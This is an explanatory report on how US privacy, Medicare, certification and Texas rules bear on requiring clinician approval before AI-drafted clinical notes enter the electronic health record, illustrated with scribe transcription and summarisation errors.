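# Human approval before AI-drafted clinical notes enter the health record under HIPAA

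## How AI drafts a clinical note, and which rules apply

A clinical note is a doctor's, nurse's or therapist's written record of a visit, covering what the patient reported, what the examination found, and what the clinician decided and why. Other clinicians use it to treat the patient, insurers pay claims based on it, and courts read it when care has gone wrong. In the United States, most notes are stored in an electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a clinic's or hospital's patient charts. Software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, now writes the first draft of many notes. In this report, a *note agent* is any such software, whether it only drafts and summarises or can also use tools that read and write the EHR.

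A note agent's output is a *draft* until the responsible clinician signs it. With the *signature*, that clinician takes responsibility for the text. A *record entry* is a finished note in the patient's record, and an *approval gate* is a technical rule that stops a draft from becoming a record entry until an authorised clinician signs it. US law affects this process through federal privacy rules, Medicare's rules, state statutes and a certification program for EHR software, and it is easy to attribute a duty to the wrong one.

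### From the exam room to the chart

In NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), Mara Gordon, a family physician in Camden, New Jersey, describes asking the patient for permission, starting a smartphone app and setting the phone on the desk. Speech-recognition software separates the doctor's voice from the patient's, and from a relative's if one is present. The audio goes to a cloud service and does not stay on the phone. After the visit, the software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a note formatted for the specialty and type of visit. Most such systems delete the recording and their own copy of the note after a set period.

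The clinician then checks the draft against their memory of the visit, corrects it, signs it and files it in the EHR. The earlier steps can run unattended, so catching mistakes depends mostly on this review.

Errors can enter a draft note at more than one stage. Gordon writes that AI scribes are known to confuse "I do" with "I do not", which could reverse a patient's answer about chest pain. That looks like a transcription error. Another of Gordon's examples looks like an error of interpretation. A patient with metastatic cancer did not believe the diagnosis, despite several conversations with an oncologist, a surgeon and Gordon, and the draft stated as fact that the patient had been misdiagnosed. The transcript of that visit may have been accurate, in which case comparing the draft with it could expose the error. The same comparison would not catch a dropped "not", because the transcript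 would contain the same mistake. A reviewer would need the recording, which the vendor may have deleted.

Errors can also spread from one AI tool to another. Eileen Kim, who teaches internal medicine at the University of California San Diego and specialises in clinical informatics, explained to NPR how this happens. An overloaded doctor has no time to review the draft properly, so the error goes into the chart. A second AI tool then reads the chart and repeats the error.

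### Scribes, summarisers and agents that write

Gordon's app is an *ambient scribe*, which records a conversation and drafts a note from it. A *chart summariser* instead condenses old notes, test results and letters from the existing record into a digest that a clinician can read before a visit or at discharge. Its sources include any mistakes that people and software have already written into the record, and it has no conversation to check them against, so it is a plausible candidate for the second tool in Kim's account.

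An *agent that can write to the EHR* may do either of these jobs, but it can also act on the result. It does this by calling tools, which are defined operations that other software makes available to it. One of these may create a note or change a field in the chart. Outside software usually reaches EHR data through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard data format and programming interface. When a scribe only displays its draft on a screen, a person has to transfer it into the record, but a writing agent can enter the draft itself unless the system requires a person's approval first.

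Gordon, a practising doctor, calls ambient scribes "all the rage" and says they are used everywhere from the gynaecologist's office to the emergency room. The products range from modules inside the EHR to free apps that doctors can download, and many physicians Gordon knows run them on their own phones. This account is a personal impression, not a count, and it covers only scribes.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification program for EHR software. The standard interface that certification has required so far is for reading charts, so an outside agent that writes to a chart depends on whatever access the EHR vendor and the hospital have chosen to give it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, lists FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions" among the program's future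 priorities. In the rule, ONC also anticipates products that combine FHIR with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside data.

In a hypothetical visit to a small clinic, a patient mentions that penicillin once caused hives, but the clinic's note agent drafts "no known drug allergies". This is worse than leaving the allergies section blank, which would prompt the next clinician to ask. A signed note from a colleague that rules out drug allergies gives that clinician a reason not to ask.

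Any of these tools can produce the same line. A scribe's speech recognition may miss a word, or its language model may insert the stock phrase that many notes use here. A summariser may copy the line from an older note, written before the patient mentioned the reaction. If a writing agent also updates the EHR's structured allergy list, the error can do more harm, because prescribing software checks that list to decide whether to warn about a drug. A later order for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, could then go through without an alert.

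### What HIPAA covers

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main federal law on the privacy of health information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules under it, and its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces them. The rules protect *protected health information* (PHI), meaning identifiable health information that a covered entity or a business associate holds. PHI in electronic form is called *ePHI*. The clinic's recording, transcript and draft are all PHI even before anyone signs the note.

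A *covered entity* is a health plan, a health care clearinghouse or a provider that bills electronically. HHS describes a clearinghouse as an organisation that enables the exchange of data between providers and insurers. HHS refers to "most" providers because a practice that takes only cash and sends no electronic claims can fall outside the law. A *business associate* is an outside party that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI for a covered entity, such as a company that processes a clinic's recordings. HIPAA requires a contract between the two, called a business associate agreement (BAA). A free app on a doctor's phone without a BAA is therefore a problem from the first recording, however good its encryption. HHS does not certify products as compliant, so the label "HIPAA-compliant" is the vendor's own claim.

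Three sets of HIPAA rules matter for a note agent, and the penicillin case shows how far each one reaches.

The Privacy Rule governs who may use or disclose protected health information (PHI) and for what purposes. It also gives patients rights over their records, including the right to see them and request corrections. A patient who spots an allergy error in the note can ask the clinic to amend it, but by then the error is already in the chart.

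The Security Rule applies only to ePHI. It requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rule defines integrity more narrowly than everyday usage does, to mean that nobody has altered or destroyed the data in an unauthorised manner. On this reading, whether an error in a note breaches the integrity requirement depends largely on what the clinic has authorised. If a doctor reads a note and signs it without noticing a false allergy entry, that probably isn't a breach, but it arguably is one if an agent files the entry by itself in a clinic whose policy forbids unsigned entries.

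The Breach Notification Rule requires a covered entity to notify the affected people, HHS and, in larger cases, the news media when someone obtains or discloses unsecured PHI without permission. A leaked recording of the visit could trigger this requirement, but a mistaken allergy entry in the note does not.

None of these rules requires a clinician to sign a note. The Security Rule's "person or entity authentication" standard requires proof that a user or program is who or what it claims to be. The name can be confusing because Medicare calls signing an entry "authenticating".

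The Security Rule also divides the "implementation specifications" under many of its general standards into *required* and *addressable* ones. An organisation must carry out a required specification, such as giving every user a unique identifier. For an addressable one, such as automatic logoff or the encryption of stored data, it must first assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting. If so, it must adopt the measure. If not, it must document the reason and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. An addressable specification is therefore not optional, and a clinic that leaves its note agent's stored drafts unencrypted without a written assessment explaining why has broken the rule.

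### Where the other duties come from

Since HIPAA does not supply the signature, the duty has to come from elsewhere.

| Source of duty | Whom it binds | What it means for an AI-drafted note |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Covered entities and business associates | Protects the PHI in recordings, transcripts, drafts and entries; has no rule that a clinician must sign |
| Medicare rules | Providers that take part in Medicare or bill it | Require the responsible clinician's signature |
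| State law | Clinicians, facilities and others in that state | Governs consent to recording and the keeping of medical records; varies by state |
| EHR certification | Developers that seek certification | Sets functions that certified software must have; does not oblige a clinician to sign |

State law determines whether Gordon's question at the start of the visit is a legal requirement or only a courtesy. Some states require everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records it, while others require the consent of only one participant.

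EHR certification differs from the other rules because ONC describes its program as voluntary. In practice, hospitals need it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that they rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. This link helps explain why people confuse the voluntary software standard with the Medicare incentive to meet it.

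HTI-5 also cuts 14 of the 60 criteria in ONC's health IT certification program and revises another seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The other 39 are unchanged. ONC kept the foundational privacy and security requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

ONC has dropped the "model card" requirement, effective December 28, 2026. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to offer its users 31 facts about that tool, including its training data, known risks and performance. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that compliance discouraged investment. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the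 real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. That argument has merit for note agents too. A rule about predictive tools was never obviously aimed at a scribe that only writes prose, but the committee that buys one needs much the same facts and now has to ask for them in the contract.

### Where the Security Rule stands in December 2026

The Security Rule now in force is 23 years old, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, which describes the pending overhaul as the first major update in more than a decade. OCR issued the proposed amendments on December 27, 2024, and they appeared in the Federal Register in January 2025. HHS justified them by citing a rise in attacks, with reports of large breaches increasing by 102 percent between 2018 and 2023 and the number of people affected increasing by 1,002 percent. In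 2023 alone, large breaches affected more than 167 million people.

The amendments would remove the distinction between required and addressable specifications, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). They would also mandate multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), expand the encryption requirements, and make organisations keep an inventory of their technology and a map of their network. Fierce Healthcare reports that they would also require annual penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, and verification from business associates that their technical safeguards are in place. The clinic with the note agent would presumably have to list the agent in its inventory and obtain that verification from the vendor. It could no longer decide for itself whether to encrypt and document its reasons.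 Neither account mentions a rule on who signs a note, so even a final version would probably not address the penicillin error.

Health care organisations opposed the proposal. Clark Hill counts more than 4,000 public comments, and Fierce Healthcare counts nearly 5,000. More than 100 hospital systems and provider organisations, along with the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, asked HHS to withdraw it, citing its cost and deadlines they considered unreasonable.

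HHS had planned a final rule for May 2026. By mid-July it had moved the target to July 2027 and, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted, reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". HHS has not publicly explained the move. The new date is a non-binding planning estimate, and Clark Hill stresses that the existing rule remains fully enforceable. Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

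The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), published on November 4, still treats the amendments as a proposal and says the next step might be a second proposal instead of a final rule. The amendments would require passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source, and the trade group argues that organisations would have to guess how to comply.

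HHS did finalise HIPAA amendments that month, but they change the Privacy Rule. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, records in *Department of Health and Human Services* that the amendments appeared in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026 and take effect on January 19, 2027. Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that they cover patients' access to their records and the sharing of data, including with apps. HIPAA Path's *HIPAA's 15-Day Access Rule Is an Operational Test* gives the compliance date as July 19, 2027, and says the basic deadline for answering a patient's request for records will fall from 30 days to 15.

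The final Privacy Rule amendments and the proposed Security Rule amendments now share a target month, so a buyer of note software can easily confuse them. Any vendor page that presents the security amendments as final, or says "the new HIPAA rule" already requires multi-factor authentication, is wrong. A buyer can check by asking for the final rule's Federal Register citation. The Privacy Rule amendments have one (91 Fed. Reg. 74848), but as of early December 2026 the Security Rule amendments do not.

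## When a draft becomes part of the patient's record

HIPAA has no rule for when a draft enters the patient's record. "Enters the record" can mean that the EHR has saved the text, that people other than the author can open it, or that the responsible clinician has signed the note and others may treat it as finished.

Jinoos Yazdany, chief of rheumatology at San Francisco General Hospital, describes a decision to stop a patient's tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If the EHR stores that draft where only the doctor can open it, the mistake cannot yet mislead anyone else. If nurses can open it too, one of them might tell the patient by phone to keep taking the drug. Once the doctor has signed it, a pharmacist or another doctor has little reason to doubt it.

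### Four meanings of "the record"

Besides *draft* and *record entry*, there are two terms for collections of documents, and a text can belong to one collection but not the other.

| Term | What puts a text in it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone or something has written it, and no responsible clinician has signed it | Review and correction |
| Record entry | A clinician's signature, after which the EHR files the note as finished | Care, billing and evidence |
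| Legal health record | The organisation's own policy, within the limits of state law | The official copy for courts, insurers and others who request the chart |
| Designated record set | A federal definition based on the type of record and how the organisation uses it | The patient's right to see information and ask for changes |

A hospital has some freedom to decide what its legal health record contains, but much less to decide what belongs in the designated record set. The federal regulation *§ 164.501 Definitions*, in the eCFR, always includes a provider's medical and billing records about individuals in that set, along with any other group of records the provider uses, "in whole or in part", to make decisions about individuals. It defines a "record" as any item of information that includes PHI and that the provider, or someone acting for it, maintains, collects, uses or disseminates.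 The definition does not mention signatures or drafts, and it covers files that a vendor holds for the provider on the vendor's servers.

Patients can have a right to material that the hospital has left out of its legal health record. HHS's *Right to Access and Research* confirms that the right of access covers every designated record set, including archived and off-site information, not only the one that makes up the "medical record". The access rule in the eCFR also requires each covered entity to document which record sets patients can access. A clinic that listed its record sets before it had a note agent probably needs to revise the list.

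Patients have no right of access to psychotherapy notes. This exemption covers only a mental health professional's notes on the content of a counselling session, and only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the record. It does not cover diagnoses, treatment plans or summaries of progress, so it does not apply to a progress note that a note agent drafts for the ordinary chart.

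### Drafts that people act on

Lawyers and regulators describe the status of an unsigned draft differently. *All About AI Scribes*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, tells providers that patients have no right to see or amend drafts. ONC is more cautious, and considered the question under the information-blocking rules. Under these rules, health care providers, certified software developers and data networks face restrictions on practices that are likely to interfere with access to electronic health information (EHI). The American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking* defines EHI as the ePHI that a designated record set would include, with exceptions such as psychotherapy notes.

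According to ONC (2021), whether a draft clinical note counts as electronic health information (EHI) depends on how it is used. A draft may not be appropriate to share until someone finalises it. But if anyone uses it to make health care decisions about the patient, it falls within the designated record set and is therefore EHI, and withholding it could be information blocking. Until October 5, 2022, the information blocking rules covered only a standard list of data types. ONC treats notes by nurses and pharmacists the same way as notes by doctors.

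ONC's answer fits the regulation better than McDermott's flat statement because the definition depends on how records are used and has no exception for drafts. It is also workable when nurses can read unsigned drafts. If a nurse relies on a draft to give a dose, the draft is EHI even though no doctor has signed it, but if only the author opens it, the clinic has a good argument that it is not. The case is harder when nurses routinely work from unsigned drafts but nobody has opened a particular one. The whole queue of drafts probably counts, because the definition covers a group of records that the provider uses even in part.

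A doctor may also act on a draft before signing it. Suppose the doctor in the penicillin case reads "no known drug allergies" at noon, orders amoxicillin, then notices the mistake and signs a corrected note at six. The chart now contains an accurate note and an order that contradicts it, and only the noon draft explains the discrepancy. Under ONC's reasoning, that draft became EHI when the doctor relied on it. But the right of access in the eCFR lasts only as long as the provider maintains the information, so if the EHR overwrote the draft at six, the patient can no longer request it. It may also be impossible to tell whether the doctor relied on the draft or misremembered the visit.

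A doctor may base a decision on a chart summary that disappears when the window is closed. The designated record set consists of records that someone maintains, and HHS does not require a provider to recreate information that no longer exists in order to answer a request. The clinic should check that no copy of the summary remains, because a vendor may keep one in its logs on the clinic's behalf. If it does, and the doctor used the summary to treat the patient, the copy plausibly belongs to the set.

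James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, would include an AI output in the legal record if it materially informed or documented a clinical decision. A summary that influenced a decision should therefore go into the record, but a clinic can't follow this rule if its tool never saves summaries. The clinic could save every summary that a doctor opens, or require the doctor to copy the relevant facts into the note.

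### Which step the gate should control

Storing a draft needs the least control. The draft has to be kept somewhere while it waits for review, and an encrypted copy that only the responsible clinician can open can't mislead anyone else. Banning drafts from the EHR could also lead people to keep them on phones and vendors' websites, where the clinic has less control over them.

The approval gate should make it impossible for the note agent to file a finished note, whatever instructions it receives and however long the draft has been waiting. A rule that automatically finalises drafts after 72 hours would defeat the gate's purpose, even if a clinician's name appeared at the bottom of the note.

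Hiding an unsigned draft from other staff could delay care. On a hospital ward, for example, the night nurse may need the evening's plan before the doctor has had time to sign it. However, showing the nurse the draft exposes the patient to its errors and weakens the hospital's argument for withholding it from the patient. A FHIR status code can label the text preliminary, but the nurse can still act on it. A sensible default is to show a draft only to the responsible clinician and those helping to finish it, and to make wider access a deliberate choice for particular types of note.

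The three steps are no longer distinct when an agent writes to a structured field. If it adds "no known drug allergies" to the allergy list, the change may take effect immediately, without a draft stage. A person therefore has to approve the change before the EHR saves it.

### Audio, transcripts and prompts

A note agent also produces material that nobody intends to file, which can include the recording, the transcript, technical logs and the prompts (the instructions and chart extracts that the software sends to the language model).

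HHS addressed recordings in 2002, long before AI scribes. The Privacy Rule does not require a provider to record conversations or to keep a recording after transcription. If the provider keeps recordings and uses them to make decisions about the patient, the recordings may be part of the designated record set. HHS gave the example of a health plan that tapes calls to its advice line. A member has no right to the tapes if the plan keeps them only to review customer service.

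A scribe's recording is harder to classify because the clinic uses it to write a note that later decisions depend on. McDermott thinks whether it belongs to the designated record set depends on context, timing and the clinician's habits. The firm warns that a busy clinician who knows a recording exists may put off finishing the note, which raises the risk that the recording or transcript becomes part of the set by default. Until the note is finished, the recording or transcript may be the only full account of the visit.

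In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Washington State court considered a patient's claim to an AI scribe's recording of her visit. Gail Renee Raphael had asked The Vancouver Clinic for the audio of a telehealth visit in which her doctor withdrew as her physician. According to Henry, in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge ruled on August 7, 2026 that helping doctors prepare a written record is an "administrative purpose", which state law exempts from patient access. Henry was writing for the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief supporting that position. The brief compared recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that only the final note reflects the physician's professional judgement.

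The decision gives other clinics limited protection because it comes from a trial court and, in Henry's account, rests on the wording of a state statute. HIPAA's right of access has no general exemption for administrative purposes, so a clinic that consults old recordings when deciding on treatment could still have to hand them over. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that the dispute may be a sign of more litigation.

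Prompts and logs are easier to keep outside the designated record set. Holland & Hart's *Guide to Patient Access* explains that peer-review files and quality-control records might fall outside it, even when they contain PHI, because their purpose is not to make decisions about individuals. Alaap Shah, also of Epstein Becker Green, recommends putting clinician-reviewed content in the record, applying a retention policy to drafts, and keeping system logs and confidence scores in separate technical files. But if doctors regularly consult a technical file to decide how to treat someone, storing it separately will not keep it out of the set.

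Neither boundary prevents a court from ordering disclosure. Most malpractice cases include a request for all relevant digital communications and metadata in the EHR, according to *Always On*, a guide from the insurer ProAssurance. Raw audio could be even more useful to a patient's lawyer.

IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* essay by Goodman and Morgan, reports that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the AI-drafted note is final, mainly for fear of malpractice suits. The estimate is rough because hospitals have not published their policies, and it relies on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks.

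Deleting the transcript removes evidence that could expose a bad note. In the essay's hypothetical case, a patient describes back pain "like fire" that hurts to touch but does not worsen with movement. The draft reduces this to musculoskeletal pain and recommends physical therapy. The patient's words might have led another doctor to consider shingles without a rash. But there are also good reasons to delete the transcript. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that doctors used to leave asides and off-the-record remarks out of the permanent record. A full transcript preserves them, along with details about relatives who never agreed to a recording.

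In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) propose, as a compromise, that the clinic keep the audio under restricted access until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period of quality checks, and then delete it irreversibly. A reviewer could then catch errors that the transcript alone cannot reveal, such as a dropped "not". But if the clinic deletes the audio when the doctor signs the note, the recording will be gone before the patient has had a chance to read the note. A fixed period that starts when the patient receives the note would preserve the evidence for longer, but would reduce privacy somewhat.

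A clinic's vendor has to follow whatever retention period the clinic chooses. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) advises that the contract state who owns and controls recordings, transcripts and summaries, how long the vendor keeps them, and how deletion stops when a party must preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit (a litigation hold). State law sets how long providers must keep medical records. McDermott notes that HIPAA's six-year period applies to certain compliance documents, so a vendor that cites "six years under HIPAA" for visit audio has probably misread the rule.

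### What signing sets off

Besides having a legal effect, signing a note often starts several processes in the EHR. Many systems then release the note to the patient portal, the website or app where patients read their records. Once the note is final, the clinic can no longer justify a delay in releasing it by calling it a draft. The delay would have to fall under one of the nine exceptions to the information-blocking rules, and the American College of Physicians stresses that whoever restricts access bears the burden of proof.

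A patient may not read a note after it is released. According to ONC guidance reproduced in CHCANYS's *New ONC FAQs Published in Feb 2022* (2022), the information-blocking rules do not expressly require anyone to alert patients to new information. A patient who never opens the portal will not notice the note's instruction to continue tacrolimus.

Other clinicians may see the note, including those at hospitals that exchange records with the clinic. The billing department also uses it to choose the codes for an insurance claim. If the draft listed an examination that never took place, the clinic might charge for it. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Charting with AI* warns that false claims to Medicare can bring triple damages under the False Claims Act, and that "reckless disregard" for the truth is enough for liability, even without intent to defraud.

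### Correcting a signed note

Before signing, the clinician can replace "continue" with "stop" in the draft. After signing, the usual remedy is an *addendum*, a new signed and dated text attached to the original. The EHR keeps the earlier wording because other people may already have acted on it, and later readers need to know what those people saw. HHS's commentary on the Privacy Rule, reprinted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, cites a working group's recommendation that patients should be able to supplement their records, but that this should not imply deleting or altering them.

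Patients can start the process themselves by requesting an amendment under HIPAA. The rule in the eCFR gives a covered entity 60 days to act, with one extension of up to 30 days. If it accepts the request, it must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or link to it. It may refuse if the existing information is accurate and complete. In the penicillin case, a clinic that has deleted the audio and transcript may be able to check the signed note only against the patient's memory.

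If a clinic refuses a patient's request to amend a record, it must do so in writing. The patient can respond with a statement of disagreement, and the clinic may add a rebuttal. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the clinic must link the request, the refusal and any statement or rebuttal to the disputed record. If the patient submitted a statement, later disclosures of the disputed information must include this material or an accurate summary of it.

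When a clinic accepts an amendment, it must make reasonable efforts to inform people whom the patient identifies as needing the correction. It must do the same for others, including business associates, that it knows have the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. These could include the note agent's vendor. The duty does not cover recipients the clinic does not know about, such as a hospital that received the note from another hospital, so some copies may remain uncorrected.

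The false statement may also have spread within the clinic. An addendum to the visit note does not change the structured allergy list, which someone must correct separately. Later notes and chart summaries may repeat the statement without a link to its source.

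## What a clinician's signature means in law

No single binding US rule requires every provider to review an AI-drafted note, not just sign it, before it enters the patient's record. The approval gate therefore can't be justified simply by saying that the law requires it. HIPAA does not require anyone to sign a note. A Medicare regulation does, but it covers only hospitals and does not keep unsigned notes out of the record. The Texas legislature considered almost exactly this review requirement in 2025, then passed something narrower.

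### HIPAA's late and narrow signature standard

HIPAA's signature standard dates from 2026 and does not apply to clinical notes. HHS first proposed one in August 1998, in the same document as the Security Rule. It chose the digital signature, which uses cryptography to tie a document to its signer. The method had to confirm who had signed, reveal any change to the text, and leave evidence strong enough to stop the signer from denying the signature later (nonrepudiation).

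Even that proposal would not have required a doctor to sign a note. It specified how to sign a "transaction" electronically, and applied only when an organisation chose to do so or when another HIPAA standard required a signature on one. Transactions were financial and administrative exchanges such as claims, payments and referrals.

HHS then left signatures out of the final Security Rule. The Federal Register's *Health Insurance Reform* (2003) records that the final rule "adopts only security standards", with a signature rule to follow later. HHS did not adopt the signature standard because feedback indicated that the technology was not yet mature, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2022), the HHS agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and some disabled people.

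HHS adopted a standard for electronic signatures in *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), which appeared on March 24, 2026. The law firm Covington's *CMS Finalizes HIPAA Standard for Electronic Signatures in Health Care Claims Attachments* (2026) points out that the standard applies only to claims attachments, which are documents, such as a surgeon's report, that a provider sends to an insurer to support a claim. Providers and insurers have until May 26, 2028 to comply.

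Laboratories had worried that the rule would change how doctors sign test orders. HHS answered that the rule "imposes no new requirements on clinical workflows". The signature goes on the package of documents when the provider sends it, and only if the insurer asks for one. Whoever submits the claim can sign the package or authorise a delegate to sign it, without going back to the clinician who wrote the note. HHS did not specify when a signature is necessary, and left that to other laws, accreditors, insurers and the industry.

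In the penicillin case, a billing clerk could therefore put a compliant digital signature on a package containing the line "no known drug allergies". The signature would help prove who sent the file and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that a doctor had read it. If a vendor advertises signatures that meet "the HIPAA standard", a buyer should ask whether the vendor means signatures on the note or on the claims package.

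### The rule for hospitals

The federal rule closest to an approval requirement is 42 CFR 482.24(c)(1), one of Medicare's conditions of participation for hospitals. It requires every entry in a patient's medical record to be readable and complete and to show its date and time. Whoever was responsible for providing the service, or for evaluating it, must also authenticate the entry "in written or electronic form" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020).

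State agencies or accreditation organisations check whether hospitals comply. State surveyors use a manual that contains each regulation and CMS's guidelines for interpreting it (CMS, 2006). The guideline for this regulation, labelled A-0450, appears in CMS's *Revised Appendix A, “Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals”* (2009). CMS changed several of the manual's guidelines on medical records in March 2026, but its *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list A-0450 among the changes.

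A-0450 sets a fairly demanding procedure for authenticating an entry. The hospital needs a method that requires each author to take "a specific action" to verify that the entry is accurate and that it is theirs or their responsibility. The hospital must also be able to show that the practitioner authenticated the entry after it was created. The signature needs its own date and time, because the date already on the document may be that of the visit. For electronic entries, the hospital must demonstrate how it prevents alterations after signing.

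CMS also rules out *auto-authentication*, in which a practitioner signs an entry that they cannot review, for example because nobody has transcribed it yet. A doctor does this by signing an empty note at the end of a visit and letting the agent fill it in a minute later. Nor does a practitioner authenticate an entry by failing to disapprove it within a set period. A hospital rule that finalises drafts after 72 hours therefore conflicts with CMS's reading of the regulation.

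However, neither the regulation nor A-0450 keeps an unsigned note out of the record. CMS uses "entry" for text that may not have been authenticated yet, unlike a record entry. The regulation's next paragraph requires practitioners to authenticate orders "promptly", but the paragraph on entries in general has no such word. According to a Physicians Practice (2026) article on AI scribes, the hospital conditions taken as a whole require prompt completion of records. A hospital would probably comply if nurses could read a draft at noon and the doctor signed it at six.

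A hospital can set the missing timing in its own policies. The regulation requires authentication to be "consistent with hospital policies and procedures", and surveyors examine those policies. If a hospital's policy bars the EHR from filing unsigned notes, a surveyor who finds unsigned notes on file has grounds to object. The approval gate also gives the hospital evidence to show surveyors, who sample open and closed records, ask for a demonstration of the system's security features and check that each document was authenticated after it was created.

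The regulation is binding, but A-0450 only interprets it. HHS publishes CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) with a disclaimer that its guidance documents do not have the force of law. A hospital could argue that the regulation's word "authenticated" permits a looser method, but it would have little reason to, because the surveyors who inspect it work from the manual.

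The bigger limit is that these conditions apply only to hospitals. They generally cover a clinic that a hospital runs as one of its own departments, but not an independent practice. The same doctor may therefore be subject to A-0450 on a hospital ward but not in a private office. The small clinic in the penicillin case is outside the rule if only its doctors own it.

### What Medicare asks for before it pays

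For an independent practice, the pressure to sign comes from payment. Reviewers at the private contractors that handle Medicare claims can ask for the note behind a bill. CMS warns in its fact sheet *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) that it may deny a claim if the clinician's signature is missing. When a human scribe has written the entry, the clinician signs it, and the scribe doesn't have to sign or be identified.

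CMS revised the fact sheet in July 2025, and CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* (2025) lists artificial intelligence among the additions. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that the revision requires a physician or other qualifying practitioner to sign records "transcribed by another party, including artificial intelligence or dictation software", so CMS in effect treats the note agent as it would a human scribe.

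Medicare reviewers expect a signature on documentation whoever or whatever wrote it, so it would be hard to argue that a note agent's drafts are exempt because they are not strictly "transcribed". The word does fit them poorly, since a language model selects, condenses and rephrases, and a chart summariser has no speech to transcribe.

Contractors' guidance explains more clearly what the signature means. Noridian Medicare's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* says that by signing a scribe's note, the clinician affirms that it adequately documents the care. CSSC Operations' *Medicare Medical Records* says that a dictated or transcribed note is not acceptable for payment without a valid signature "finalizing and approving" it, and that typing the provider's name at the bottom of an unsigned note does not make it acceptable. A note agent that prints "Dr. Lee" under its draft has therefore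 not obtained a signature. CGS Medicare's *CERT Signature Errors on the Rise* (2025) reported a growing number of denials in its region over missing, illegible or undated signatures.

If a practice discovers unsigned notes months later, each note's author can submit a signed statement, called a signature attestation, in place of the missing signature. CMS does not accept late signatures beyond the short delay that transcription causes, but it will usually consider an attestation whatever its date, except for orders. Correcting a note's contents is harder. CGS Medicare (2025) advises that amendments should be occasional and that providers should not make them after Medicare has requested the documentation. After that request, the doctor may still be able to attest to the note but can no longer correct it for that claim.

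It is doubtful that Medicare's signature requirements are law. Glaser (2022), a health lawyer at Fredrikson & Byron, argues in ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature* that a Medicare manual cannot require anything unless a statute or regulation supports it. Glaser knows of none that makes a signature a condition of payment. The ban on late signatures also seemed invented to Glaser, because people can sign documents late and Medicare would need some authority to refuse them. Glaser adds that, under the manual, contractors who find a deficient signature should allow 20 days for an attestation.

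Glaser was writing about the 2021 fact sheet, which CMS revised the following month to remove "ambiguous content that was causing confusion". But the objection is about legal authority, so it applies just as well to the 2025 passage on AI. HHS's own labels support it. The department's guidance library describes the fact sheet, in CMS's *MLN Product (Updated); Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2022), as "Subregulatory Guidance". According to the disclaimer on CMS's *Updates to the Medical Record Documentation Guidance* (2025), the library's contents generally "lack the force and effect of law". The hospital regulation does not supply that authority, because it governs participation in Medicare, not payment for a particular claim.

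Glaser's argument is probably right and could help a practice appeal a denied claim, but it is a poor basis for choosing note software. A practice that left its notes unsigned would have to repeat the argument for each denial, and its billing would depend on winning those appeals.

### Texas and the words "before entering"

Kolkhorst's original *S.B. No. 1188* would have written most of the argument for an approval gate into Texas law. It would have required a practitioner who uses AI to check its output for accuracy "before entering the information in the patient's electronic health record". The House amended the bill, the Senate accepted the changes on May 28, 2025, and the law took effect that September. The final text, in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, differs on almost every point that matters for an AI agent that drafts notes.

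| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | "Diagnostic or other purposes" | Diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment |
| What the practitioner reviews | All information obtained through the AI process | All records created with AI |
| Standard for the review | Accuracy for that patient | Texas Medical Board standards for medical records |
| Timing | Before entry in the EHR | Not stated |
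| Telling patients about the AI | Not required | Required |
| Sanctions | Possible licensing discipline for any violation; loss of Medicaid payment | Civil penalties; possible licensing discipline from the third violation |

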